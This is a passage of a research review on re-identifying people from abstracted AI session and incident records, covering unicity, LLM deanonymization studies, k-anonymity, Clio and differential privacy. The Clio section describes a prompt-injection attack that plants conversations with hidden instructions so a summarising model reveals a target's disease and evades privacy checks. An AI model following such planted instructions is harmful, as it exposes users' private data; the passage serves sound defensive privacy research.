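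A provider that tested these records on 1,000 users would conclude that they identify nearly everyone, even though they identify hardly anyone among all 10 million users. In real data, some patterns are more common than others, and a long tail of rare ones makes the share of people identified fall more gradually as the population grows. Rocher and colleagues therefore describe each kind of data with two numbers, its entropy and the heaviness of its tail, which they estimate from an attack's accuracy on several smaller groups. For instance, if an attack identifies 99% of 100 people and 80% of 1,000, their model predicts that it will identify about 21% of 10,000.

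How quickly accuracy falls as the population grows can matter more than accuracy in a small group. Among 100 people, one face recognition system performed about as well as software that recognises authors by their writing. According to the model, the face system would still identify 62% of the world's population from a single photograph, while the accuracy of authorship software drops quickly once there are more than 100 to 1,000 candidates. The model predicts a quick drop for Creţu and colleagues' interaction profiles too. But *Expanding the attack surface* (2022) found that the accuracy of its profiling attack fell only slowly with population size for both locations and grocery purchases.

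Extrapolation also becomes unreliable when the sample is a small fraction of the population. When Rocher and colleagues predicted accuracy in a population from a tenth of it, their typical error was 5.1 percentage points for exact matching and 10.2 for machine-learning attacks. When they used a thousandth, the errors grew to 29 and 23 points, only slightly better than the 35 and 29 points from random guessing. A provider with 10 million users that tests 10,000 of them would be extrapolating from a thousandth.

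### What carries over to AI label sequences

The evidence on times applies best to abstracted AI incident records. Making times coarser hardly protected phone users but made a large difference in the hospital log, probably because the studies differ in how much the rest of each point reveals. Knowing which of 10,000 shops someone used can supply up to 13.3 bits of information, so a purchase remains informative even with a vague date. Knowing which of 16 hospital activities took place supplies at most 4 bits, so most of the identifying power comes from the time. Labels from a short list resemble the hospital's activities, so removing or coarsening their times should protect users much more than it protected cardholders.

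The percentages for phand card records don't apply to incident records, because phone and card records follow a person for months, while an incident record usually covers one session. They would be comparable only if a stable pseudonym linked many sessions. The hospital log is closer in scale because each case covers one stay, but it has only 1,049 patients, and the same information would single out a smaller share of a large AI service's millions of users. However, agent sessions are often longer than the hospital stays, which average 14 events, and each known step narrows the search.

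An attacker is also more likely to know where someone shops than what steps their AI assistant took, because friends and strangers can see the shopping, but few people besides the user and anyone with access to the logs see the steps. Creţu and colleagues' attack suggests that an attacker with logs of a person's other sessions might still recognise that person's habits. It is less clear that this would work for AI agents than for phones, because a caller decides whom to ring and when, while an agent chooses many of its own steps. A sequence of tool calls may therefore reveal as much about the model as about the user, and a model update could change the pattern for everyone at once.

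## Can AI session records be traced back to their users?

Researchers have traced published AI conversations back to the people who took part, but they had the text. There is much less evidence on whether records that keep only labels, times and sizes can be traced, and most of it concerns related questions, such as whether people have stable working habits.

### Published interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) studied the 125 interviews with scientists. A language model judged that 24 of these interviews mentioned at least one published work, and a widely available model with web search found the publication behind six of those. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

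Some of the six publications were theses or dissertations, which have a single author and so identified the interviewee. A paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities to those authors, although a colleague who knows how they divided the work might be able to tell which one was interviewed. Some interviewees had criticised their collaborators or described uses of AI that might break an institution's rules, so being identified could harm them.

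The interviews were easier to trace than many AI sessions would be. The interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent project from first idea to final output, and drew out more detail with follow-up questions. Marta's venue enquiry can't be matched to a publication, but her transcript contains names and a staff file, which the scientists had no reason to share. Li also expects the risk to grow, because some interviewees described work that hadn't yet been published.

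Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". People who use an assistant for everyday work don't usually write with publication in mind.

### Text matching at scale

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on 33 of the same interviews. Their system named 11 scientists. They judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile, but they couldn't fully verify these judgments.

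They therefore ran larger tests on people whose identities they already knew. They measured recall, the share of targets the attack correctly identified, and precision, the share of its guesses that were right. An attacker can usually raise precision by guessing only when confident, but this lowers recall.

| Test | Candidates | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News | Anyone on the open web | 67% | 90% |
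| Matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 99% |
| Matching Reddit users across different film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |
| Matching 5,000 Reddit users to their own posts from before or after a one-year gap | 10,000 | About 33% | 99% |

The film test was hard because most people had mentioned few films in both places, and almost half had mentioned only one. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for people with one film in common to 48.1% for people with ten or more.

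A larger pool of candidates gave only modest protection. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000, and Lermen and colleagues project about 45% with a million. The matching used descriptions that a language model had written from each person's posts, and these were written to keep identifying details. A provider that replaces a transcript with a free-text summary may therefore protect the user very little, unless whoever writes the summary deliberately leaves those details out.

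Recall would probably be lower for ordinary users. The Hacker News users had linked their own LinkedIn profiles, though the researchers removed the links, names and handles before testing. People who publish their identity may be less careful about what else they reveal. Splitting a Reddit account in two means the correct match is known, but the halves are likely to resemble each other more than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate. Lermen and colleagues accept that these biases may inflate recall, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply to real attacks.

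Precision could be much lower in practice, because everyone sought in these tests was among the candidates. In the LinkedIn test, the attack guessed wrongly in about 0.5% of searches. If an attacker ran 10,000 searches and only 100 of the people sought were among the candidates, the same rates would produce about 45 right answers and 46 wrong ones.

The study also includes a crude test of records without text. An older matching method, using only the forums each person had posted in, identified almost none of the Reddit users with a one-year gap, even at 90% precision. That is encouraging for coarse records, but the comparison changes the method as well as the data, and a newer method might do far better, as Creţu and colleagues' did with phone records.

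### What remains when the text is gone

TraceLab, the coding-agent dataset that Zhu and colleagues released, is a real example of session records without text. Its website lists what each shared row contains, and the right-hand column below gives possible matches for each field. Zhu and colleagues report no attempt to re-identify anyone.

| Field kept | What someone could match it to |
|---|---|
| The time of each step and the duration of each tool call | The log on the user's computer, the times of published code changes, or a colleague's memory of who was working |
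| The model used at each step | Knowledge of which product and version a person uses |
| The number of tokens read, written and reused from memory at each step | The provider's usage records or the user's own log |
| The names of the tools and how often they ran | The user's own log or a published session |
| The length of each message and tool input | Any copy of the text itself |
| Random codes for the user, project and session | Other rows with the same code |

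Besides the messages and tool text, the release leaves out file paths, repository addresses, computer names and usernames. Software checks each contribution again on upload and rejects it if anything sensitive remains. The software checks for sensitive content, so a pattern of times or lengths would pass.

Message lengths can link a record to a copy of the conversation. Suppose three consecutive messages each have a length that only one message in 200 shares. If the lengths are independent, a random run of three messages would match all three lengths about once in 8 million times. An outsider could sometimes find the match by measuring messages in a chat history that a developer has published. A provider could do the same by comparing exact token counts with its usage records. Rounding the lengths and token counts would weaken both kinds of match.

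The pool of possible users is also small and partly known, because Zhu and colleagues collected the data from their own research group's daily work. The first release covered 43 people, and by late July 2026 the public data covered 52. Of these, 46 had used Claude Code and 26 had used Codex, so 20 had used both and only six had used Codex alone. Someone who knows that a member of the group never uses Claude Code can narrow the search for that person to six candidates without using any timestamps.

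The data have become more detailed since the first release, in which a single label for shell and command executions covered 76% of all tool calls. The second version also records which programs those commands ran, according to SyFI's *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (2026), a post from the group's lab. The added detail helps engineers because a file listing finishes almost at once, while a Python script can run for minutes. It also splits the least revealing label into many narrower ones, some of which may apply to only one person in the group.

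### Do people have recognisable habits?

To match times or lengths, an attacker needs another record of the same session. An attacker who has only a person's other sessions must instead recognise how that person works, which is possible only if the person's habits are stable and show up in the labels.

*SWE-chat* offers some evidence that users' styles are stable across sessions. Its coding sessions come from 589 users, 78% of whom contributed more than one. A language model sorted the sessions into four styles: the user corrects the agent precisely while keeping the same goal, makes vague requests, changes the goal midway, or does none of these. On average, 74.5% of a user's sessions fell into that user's most common style.

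This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone with one session always matches their own most common style, and someone with two matches at least half the time. If the average includes the 22% of users with a single session, the others match only about 67% of the time. Labeling errors can have the opposite effect by making a consistent person look inconsistent, and the model agreed with the human labels on only 69% of test sessions. But even a perfectly stable style would reveal little, because four categories carry at most 2 bits of information, which would divide ten million users into groups averaging 2.5 million.

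In *Principal Trait Analysis*, Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for finer habits in 2,774 sessions from the same dataset. They used language models to derive traits from the text and score each session from 1 to 5. The traits included how tightly a user limits what the agent may do and whether the user insists on tests before accepting its work. Average scores stayed flat or fell slightly from one session to the next.

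A flat average shows that the group as a whole didn't change much. It would look the same if each person's scores jumped around from session to session, or if everyone behaved alike. To find out whether a trait distinguishes people, researchers would need to compare two kinds of variation:

r = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between people's long-run average scores, and σ²_within is the variance between sessions by the same person. If r is close to 1, each person's scores stay near their own average, so the trait helps to recognise them. If r is close to 0, two sessions by one person differ about as much as sessions by two different people. Neither study reports r for its users. Ikram and colleagues favoured traits whose average scores varied most between people, but averages based on two or three sessions will differ partly by chance.

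Both studies also drew these habits from text. Some habits would still be visible in a label sequence. For example, a user who demands tests before every change would tend to produce more `RUN_CODE` labels. Others would be lost, such as the habit of including error logs in a bug report, because a detailed report and a vague complaint are both labeled `USER_REQUEST`.

### The user or the agent?

A stable pattern in the labels could also come from the agent rather than the user. In the first TraceLab release, 88% of the model's steps responded to a tool's result rather than a person's message.

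Coding agents have recognisable patterns. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) tested whether software could tell which of five agents had written a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared code base with a description attached. Ghaleb removed the agents' names and automatic signatures from a dataset of 33,580 pull requests, and the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. The score is raised by Codex, which wrote 64.9% of the pull requests and was easy to recognise. When the five agents are weighted equally, the score is 0.84.

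The result most relevant to abstracted records came from 41 measurements, such as the number of commits, message length and time of day, without the text itself. These measurements gave a score of 0.85 on a more balanced sample. Some of the agents' habits were very regular, and 97% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests, for instance, began with a commit called "Initial plan". A pull request contains different information from a session log, so the scores don't transfer directly to label sequences.

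Tool names alone can reveal which agent produced a session log. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Code's three most common tools are `Bash`, `Read` and `Edit`, while Codex's are `exec_command`, `write_stdin` and `apply_patch`. Replacing these names with shared labels might still leave differences in the order and number of steps. For example, Codex often calls `write_stdin` just to wait for an earlier command to finish, which could produce a run of identical labels.

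An agent's habits partly protect its users by making different people's sessions look alike, but they can also mislead researchers. If one person in a test uses Codex and everyone else uses Claude Code, an attack will link that person's sessions perfectly just by detecting Codex, even if it detects nothing about how the person works. This is still a privacy risk within that group, but the same method would fail among a million Codex users.

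The classifier might also fail after an update. When Ghaleb trained a text-based version on the earliest 70% of pull requests and tested it on the rest, the score that weights all agents equally fell from 0.81 to 0.75. The overall drop was small, but the rarer agents became much harder to recognise.

A project's pattern can also be mistaken for a person's. A programmer working on a project in the language Go will run Go's tools every week, and may stop when the project ends. *SWE-chat* covers 707 repositories and 589 users, so this mistake would be easy to make with its data.

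### A test that would settle it

None of these studies measures the unicity of label sequences from AI sessions. Researchers could run a first test on *SWE-chat* without naming anyone, because it has many users with repeated sessions and marks which sessions belong to the same user. The test should exclude the roughly 16% of sessions that come from the repository of Entire.io, the company whose tool records the data, so that one project doesn't dominate.

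The dataset already sorts almost 2 million tool calls into 19 named categories plus "other", and these would serve as a label list. The researchers could then repeat the test with a coarser list, such as the twelve labels used for Marta's session.

The category totals allow a rough estimate. Ignoring order, they have an entropy of about 3.45 bits per call, close to the 3.50 bits in Jia and Li's data. If knowing the previous two calls reduced the uncertainty as much as it did there, about 1.9 bits per call would remain. A ten-call sequence would then carry about 19 bits, so about 19 of 10 million users would share a typical sequence.

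The first part of the test would measure unicity for different attackers. For each user, the researchers would take one session, draw one, two, four or eight known calls from it, and count how many users' sessions contain those calls in the same order. They should try both random calls, which are like the scattered ones a colleague might remember, and consecutive calls, which are like what someone might see by watching the user's screen for a few minutes. They should also try the complete sequence, which an employer with the log would have. They should run each version without timestamps, with the day of each call, and with the minute.

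The second part would test whether users can be recognized by their habits. The researchers would build a profile of each user from one week's label sequences, then try to find the same user among sessions from one, four and twelve weeks later. Some of the profiled users should be missing from the later data so that the researchers can also count false matches.

The candidates should all use the same agent, model version and programming language, to help separate the user's influence on the records from that of the agent and the project. The researchers should also compare a version that keeps only the user's actions, such as requests, corrections and approvals, with one that keeps only the agent's. Twenty people in TraceLab used both Claude Code and Codex, so the researchers could also give equivalent tools in the two agents the same labels, then try to match each person's Claude Code sessions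 to their Codex sessions. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. A much higher rate would suggest that personal habits carry over between agents, provided the two sets of sessions came from different projects.

The results still wouldn't give a reliable figure for a large provider. The 589 users are only about one in 17,000 of 10 million, and Rocher and colleagues' predictions were already poor when based on one person in 1,000. The users are also open-source programmers who chose to publish their sessions, and office workers like Marta may behave differently. A provider could run the same test on its own users and publish only the resulting percentages.

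## Does hiding each record in a group protect the people in it?

If such a test found that many label sequences were unique, a provider could alter them until each one matched several others. This would make it harder to pick out one person's record. But the group can still reveal what happened to everyone in it, and an attacker can sometimes tell its records apart.

### Making groups of identical sequences

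Samarati and Sweeney proposed this approach, k-anonymity, in 1998, and Sweeney's 2002 paper is the usual reference for it. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, defines it for a table of records and a quasi-identifier Q, which is the set of attributes an outsider might know. The table is k-anonymous if, for every record y,

|{n : y_n(Q) = y(Q)}| ≥ k.

In other words, at least k records, counting y itself, have the same values as y on Q. A common choice is k = 5. When the records are label sequences, Q has to cover the whole sequence, because an attacker might know any step of a session.

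The table shows seven sessions by seven users, before and after a provider makes them 3-anonymous.

| Session | Original labels | Released labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Marta) | `USER_REQUEST`, `READ_EXTERNAL`, `READ_PRIVATE`, `SEND_EXTERNAL`, `REPORT_DONE` | `USER_REQUEST`, `READ`, `READ`, `SEND_EXTERNAL`, `REPORT_DONE` |
| 2 | `USER_REQUEST`, `READ_PRIVATE`, `READ_PRIVATE`, `SEND_EXTERNAL`, `REPORT_DONE` | Same as session 1 |
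| 3 | `USER_REQUEST`, `READ_EXTERNAL`, `READ_EXTERNAL`, `SEND_EXTERNAL`, `REPORT_DONE` | Same as session 1 |
| 4 | `USER_REQUEST`, `READ_PRIVATE`, `RUN_CODE`, `TOOL_ERROR`, `RUN_CODE`, `REPORT_DONE` | `USER_REQUEST`, `READ`, `RUN_CODE` |
| 5 | `USER_REQUEST`, `READ_EXTERNAL`, `RUN_CODE`, `REPORT_DONE` | Same as session 4 |
| 6 | `USER_REQUEST`, `READ_PRIVATE`, `RUN_CODE`, `WRITE_PRIVATE` | Same as session 4 |
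| 7 | `USER_REQUEST`, `REFUSE`, `SEND_EXTERNAL`, `REPORT_DONE` | Deleted |

Merging the two reading labels makes sessions 1 to 3 identical. Sessions 4 to 6 match only after the provider also cuts them short at the third step. Session 7 resembles no other session, so the provider deletes it.

Of the 33 original labels, nine are gone, nine have become the vaguer `READ`, and 15 are unchanged. Investigators lose more than that count reflects, because they can no longer tell that Marta's assistant read private data before sending something out. They would probably most want to see the deleted session, in which the assistant refused and then sent data anyway.

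### Assuming that the attacker knows less

Few attackers know every step of a session, so *TLKC-Privacy Model for Process Mining*, by Rafiei, Wagner and van der Aalst, weakens the requirement for event logs. The model has four settings: T is the precision of the timestamps, L is the largest number of events the attacker knows, K is the minimum group size, and C is a limit on confidence. Any combination of up to L events that occurs in the log must match at least K people. The share of those people who have the same sensitive value, such as a particular disease, must not exceed C.

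Their software finds the smallest combinations that break this rule. It then deletes one kind of event at a time, choosing deletions that remove many of these combinations but few common patterns. In a small example with eight patients and 30 events, it keeps 24 events when L and K are both 2, compared with 18 under ordinary 2-anonymity.

How much useful data this protection removes depends heavily on whether the attacker knows the order of events. *Towards Quantifying Privacy in Process Mining* (Rafiei and van der Aalst, 2020) applies the model to the Dutch sepsis log, using groups of at least 20 records and assuming an attacker who knows up to six activities.

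| Version of the log | Events kept | Different sequences | Kinds of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15,214 | 845 | 16 |
| Attacker knows which activities took place | 15,103 | 842 | 12 |
| Attacker also knows their order | 3,997 | 34 | 6 |

The first kind of protection loses less than 1% of the events, but it does little against someone who has a patient's whole sequence. If 842 different sequences cover 1,050 patients, at least 634 patients must have a sequence that nobody else shares. Protecting against someone who knows six steps in order means losing almost three quarters of the events.

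### When everyone in the group has the same secret

Suppose the provider attaches an alert category to each record, and sessions 1 to 3 are all labeled "Data disclosure, high". Someone who knows the steps of Marta's session can't tell which of the three records is hers, but still learns her alert category because all three records have the same one.

A repair called l-diversity requires each group to contain at least l different sensitive values. If session 3 had a harmless alert instead, the group would have two values. The chance that Marta's session involved a disclosure would still be two in three, even if only 1% of sessions in the whole file did. Another repair, t-closeness, limits how far the mix of values in a group may differ from the mix in the whole file. Here disclosures make up 67% of the group and 1% of the file, so any strict limit would rule the group out.

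The t-closeness repair works by making every group look like the average, which can hide the patterns an investigator wants to find in incident records, such as certain sequences often ending in a disclosure.

A group whose members share a secret is also easy to overlook. The small hospital example from Rafiei and colleagues sets C at 50%, so no more than half of the patients who fit what the attacker knows should have the same disease. Yet in the protected version, the only two patients who entered hospital at hour 4 and left at hour 9 both have poisoning.

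When records are sequences of steps, the steps an outsider doesn't already know can themselves be the secret. Suppose a file has three different sequences, each shared by four users, and only one of the sequences contains `REFUSE`. Someone who knows that Marta's assistant refused a request learns every other step of her session, even though four users match. In a log of 31,509 loan applications with only 102 different sequences, Rafiei and van der Aalst found that applicants were hard to single out, but a few known steps often revealed much of the rest. Strict grouping made this risk much worse in the sepsis log because it made the patients' sequences more alike.

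### Why long sessions are costly

Charu Aggarwal argued in 2005 that k-anonymity loses a lot of information when records have many attributes, because hardly any two records are alike. Event logs have the same problem. Rafiei and van der Aalst (2021), in *Group-Based Privacy Preservation Techniques for Process Mining*, observe that event logs usually contain a few common sequences and many unique ones, so a provider often has to delete valuable data to form groups.

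The earlier estimate of how many users share a typical sequence, N·2^(−hL), gives a rough limit on length. Setting it equal to k gives

L = log₂(N/k) / h,

where L is now the number of steps in the sequence. With 1.5 bits per step, groups of five among 10 million users allow about 14 steps. A shared file of 10,000 incident records allows only about seven, or five if each group must have 50 members. The median coding session in Zhu and colleagues' data had 25 tool calls, so the provider would have to drop about 18 of them or merge labels until they carried much less information.

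A tenfold increase in either k or the number of users changes the limit by 2.2 steps. Sharing only incidents can lower the limit more than raising k does, because it may reduce the number of records a thousandfold. This estimate is for typical sessions, and unusual ones need even more cutting. Cutting from the end can also remove the failure itself, since an agent may work normally for 20 steps before it deletes the wrong folder.

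### Combining and undoing the groups

A group that hides a person's record in one file may not hide it from someone who has two files. Suppose a provider gives one file to a regulator and another to a research group, and Marta's session is in both. The regulator's file groups users by industry, and Marta's group has three alerts: data disclosure, deleted file and wrong recipient. The researchers' file groups users by size of firm, and her group there has data disclosure, tool failure and refused request. Anyone who has both files and knows where Marta works can infer that her alert was for data disclosure, because it is the only alert in both groups.

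Each file is 3-anonymous, with three different alerts in each group, but the two files together reveal Marta's alert. Ganta and colleagues described this kind of attack in 2008, and Cohen found that such failures can occur in real uses of k-anonymity. The provider could prevent this one by using the same groups in both files, but it may not know what other organisations will release.

An attacker can sometimes learn more than intended from a single file. Anonymising software is often designed to keep as much detail as possible, so it blurs a value only when necessary. In the example table, the provider replaced both reading labels in sessions 1 to 3 with `READ`. If the assistants in all three sessions had read the same kind of data at the second step, that label would not have needed blurring. The group must therefore contain both kinds of reading at that step, so the attacker learns that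 at least one assistant read private data before sending something out, which the released labels were supposed to hide.

Cohen calls the recovery of blurred details downcoding, and proved that for every k, there are datasets and ways of blurring them for which any method that blurs no more than necessary is vulnerable to it. With fairly natural data, the attack almost always sharpens at least three eighths of the attributes in a constant fraction of the records. With more artificial data, it can recover every attribute of every record with a probability arbitrarily close to 1. The attacker needs to know how the data are distributed, but nothing about any particular person.

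The proofs counter a common defence of k-anonymity, that it works if the quasi-identifier includes every attribute. They also defeat l-diversity and t-closeness, which become the same as k-anonymity in that case. But they don't show that a typical file of label sequences is easy to restore. Cohen's constructions need many attributes and suitable data, and Cohen hadn't tested the attack on existing software packages or found any that guarantee minimal blurring. A provider could also blur some labels more than necessary to hinder the attack, but the records would lose more detail.

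### Singling out without a name

An attacker can also single someone out by finding a description that fits exactly one record in the original data. Even an attacker who has seen no data can do this by luck. Among 365 random people, "born on 15 March" fits exactly one person about 37% of the time. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the description is so specific that it would rarely fit exactly one record by chance.

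A k-anonymous file supplies most of such a description. Suppose it shows that five sessions share a long and unusual sequence. The attacker adds a condition that each session has a one-in-five chance of meeting, such as "and began in the first 12 seconds of a minute". The probability that exactly one of the five meets it is

5 × (1/5) × (4/5)⁴ ≈ 41%.

The attacker's chance of singling out one person levels off at about 37% as groups grow, so making them larger barely helps. Cohen and Nissim proved that this attack works against k-anonymity in general, under mild assumptions about the data and the software. Cohen later used downcoding to single out many people at once with near certainty, but only under the narrower conditions downcoding requires.

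The simple attack doesn't reveal anyone's name, and the attacker can't tell whether it worked. It matters mainly for the claim that k-anonymous data are anonymous. European guidance had concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, which bears on the legal test of anonymity.

Cohen and Nissim found that publishing one exact count is safe by their test, but publishing many about the same people can single someone out.

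### The case for k-anonymity in practice

Defenders of k-anonymity argue that experts can judge what outsiders are likely to know. They also say that researchers have re-identified people mostly in badly prepared datasets, using skills that few real attackers have.

Cohen tested these arguments on records that Harvard and MIT had published from their online learning platform, EdX. The file covered 476,532 students in groups of at least five, and statistical experts had prepared it with guidance from the universities' lawyers. Cohen searched LinkedIn for 135 of the students and identified three, each of whom had failed to complete at least one course. Thousands more were potentially vulnerable. The success rate was low, but anyone could have tried the attack because it needed only a public website.

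The defence is stronger when a provider controls who receives the data. A contract can forbid a regulator or researcher from matching records against other sources, and a secure workspace can make matching difficult. A recipient with a reputation to protect has good reason to comply. These measures also make it more reasonable to assume that an attacker knows only two or three steps of a session. They offer much less protection if the recipient is an employer with its own logs, and contracts can't bind everyone who downloads a public file.

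### Clio and other summaries of conversations

AI companies also use groups to report on conversations without showing the text. The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A Claude model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio then groups similar answers into clusters and drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and a final check removes summaries that contain private information. An audit covering 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters.

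Hiding each record in a group resembles k-anonymity but doesn't provide its guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues considered formal methods difficult to apply to rich text. The conversations in a cluster are similar but not identical, so a summary of 50 of them can still include a detail that came from only one.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured the most obvious form of this leak. Mehta planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations, then checked whether they appeared in cluster summaries. When the summaries quoted sample conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters with planted strings leaked at least one. After Mehta required at least 25 conversations per cluster and masked strings that matched known patterns, none leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

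Neither result is a good estimate for Clio, whose summaries aren't meant to quote users. The perfect score after masking is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the masking rules included patterns for the planted strings. The test counted only exact copies, so it would miss a summary that identified someone in different words.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attack on their own copy of Clio in *CLIOPATRA*. The attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations that mention the known details and contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to reveal the disease. If the target's conversation is grouped with them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a summary.

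In each of 100 tests, Annamalai and colleagues mixed one synthetic medical conversation with 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset. A language model that guessed the disease without seeing any summaries was right 22% of the time. They also tried a version of the attack that answered only when it found a disease in the right summary.

| Models used to run Clio | Success of the best attack | Cases the cautious attack answered | Accuracy of those answers |
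|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

In a separate test with five known symptoms, Clio's automatic privacy check flagged none of the 163 clusters that had revealed a disease, and gave more than half of them the best possible privacy rating. The attackers could also disguise a summary as a request for a paper about Covid-19 and the revealed disease, which might get past a human reviewer.

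The attack was much weaker in larger datasets, because the planted conversations were less likely to end up in the same group as the target's. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the cautious version extracted the disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The tests also assumed that the target's conversation was in the data and that the attacker knew which models Clio used.

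### What has changed since the attack

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only clusters and totals, which Anthropic also released to the public.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) lists further safeguards. Legal and privacy teams reviewed each study's design, and staff read every cluster description before sharing it. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters. They failed to identify any, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies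 and make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases.

Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical. An attacker wouldn't know the research question or the dates in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be selected by random sampling. Sampling is a particularly strong obstacle because it can also exclude the target's conversation. If a study used 1% of eligible conversations, the target's conversation would be left out 99% of the time, however many the attacker planted. The attacker would also need to plant about 4,900 conversations to expect 49 in the sample.

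Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that the audit didn't test such attackers. They consider formal protection necessary, and found that Urania, a differentially private alternative to Clio, resisted their attack better. Anthropic's argument is convincing when the attacker is an ordinary outsider and the sample is random, but less convincing when the attacker helped design the study.

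It is also less convincing for incident records, because a provider would want to keep every serious incident rather than a random sample. Suppose the provider publishes the alerts for each label sequence once 50 users share that sequence. An attacker who knows that Marta's sequence is rare could produce it from 49 fake accounts, wait for the provider to publish the group, and remove the 49 known alerts to find hers. The attacker wouldn't need to hide instructions for a summarising model. Annamalai and colleagues outline a similar weakness in an OpenAI system that sorts conversations into fixed categories and publishes totals only for groups of 100 users, but they haven't tested it.

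A higher minimum group size would make such an attack harder, but it would also hide more of the incidents that investigators need to find. If Marta's assistant were the only one to follow the hidden instruction on the venue's page, a system that reports only groups of 50 or more would never show the incident.

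## What can differential privacy release about label sequences?

Differential privacy protects people by adding randomness to published results, so that each result would be almost as likely without any one person's data. Unlike k-anonymity, it doesn't depend on a guess about what an attacker already knows. A provider can use it to release counts and common label sequences, but the randomness hides rare events, including many that investigators want to find.

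### The definition

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed differential privacy in 2006. Kim, Gopi and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private n-gram Extraction*, define it for two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one user's data. A randomised method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

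The number ε, often called the privacy budget, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, a result can be at most e (about 2.72) times as likely with Marta's data as without it. δ allows an exception to this limit. It must be very small, because a method that published each person's full record with a probability of one in a million would satisfy the definition with δ = 10^−6. Among 10 million users, that method would expose about ten people.

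The definition also limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Marta is in a file of incident records. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, any release from that file can raise the odds from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1 (73%). An initial suspicion of 1% can rise to at most 2.7%.

The limit can be weaker if the attacker already knows that Marta is in the file and wants to know what happened in her session. Some versions of the definition cover only adding or removing a person. Under those versions, swapping one session for another counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the attacker's confidence in a guess about her session could rise from 50% to 88%.

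Budgets add up across releases. Two files that each use ε = 1 have a combined ε of at most 2, even if different organisations publish them, so the protection weakens gradually instead of failing as it did when Marta appeared in two k-anonymous files. But a provider that uses ε = 1 on the same people every month reaches ε = 12 in a year, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 160,000.

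### Adding noise to a count

The simplest tool is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number to the true answer. The size of that number depends on the sensitivity Δ, which is the most that one person's data can change the answer. The noise x has the probability density

p(x) = (ε/2Δ) · e^(−ε|x|/Δ).

The Laplace noise added to a count has a standard deviation of √2·Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one user can change the count. For a count of users, Δ is 1, so with ε = 1 the standard deviation is about 1.4, and the published count is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. If 212 users had data disclosure alerts in March, the provider would probably publish a number between 209 and 215.

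This noise also weakens the fake-account attack on minimum group sizes, because an attacker who subtracts the planted sessions can't be sure whether the one left over is Marta's or noise.

### One event, one session or one user

The guarantee of differential privacy depends on what counts as "one person's data". Event-level protection hides a single step, such as whether Marta's assistant sent something at 09:02:48. Session-level protection hides the whole session, and user-level protection hides everything Marta contributed. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each step weakens to ε = 25 for a session of 25 steps, which is practically no protection.

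If one user can contribute m sessions to the same count, the sensitivity is m, and the Laplace noise grows in proportion to m. The table assumes user-level protection with ε = 1.

| Sessions allowed per user | Standard deviation of the noise | Range that contains 95% of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | −3 to 3 |
| 10 | 14 | −30 to 30 |
| 100 | 141 | −300 to 300 |

A provider can reduce the noise by capping how many sessions each user contributes, but it then has to ignore any sessions over the cap. If it keeps one random session from a person who had 100, it will probably discard the one in which something went wrong.

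### Building sequences with a noisy prefix tree

A provider could in principle add noise to the count of every possible sequence, but nearly all of the billions of possible sequences would have a true count of zero. Chen, Fung and Desai (2011), in *Differentially Private Trajectory Data Publication*, avoided this by building sequences one step at a time. They used records from Montreal's transit agency, each listing the stations that one passenger visited in a week. Applied to label sequences, their method has five steps:

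1. Choose a maximum length h, and divide ε equally among the h positions in the sequence.
2. Group the sessions by their first label and add Laplace noise to the size of each group. Include the labels that no session starts with, because otherwise the mere appearance of a group would prove that someone's session belonged to it.
3. Drop every group whose noisy count is less than two standard deviations of the noise.
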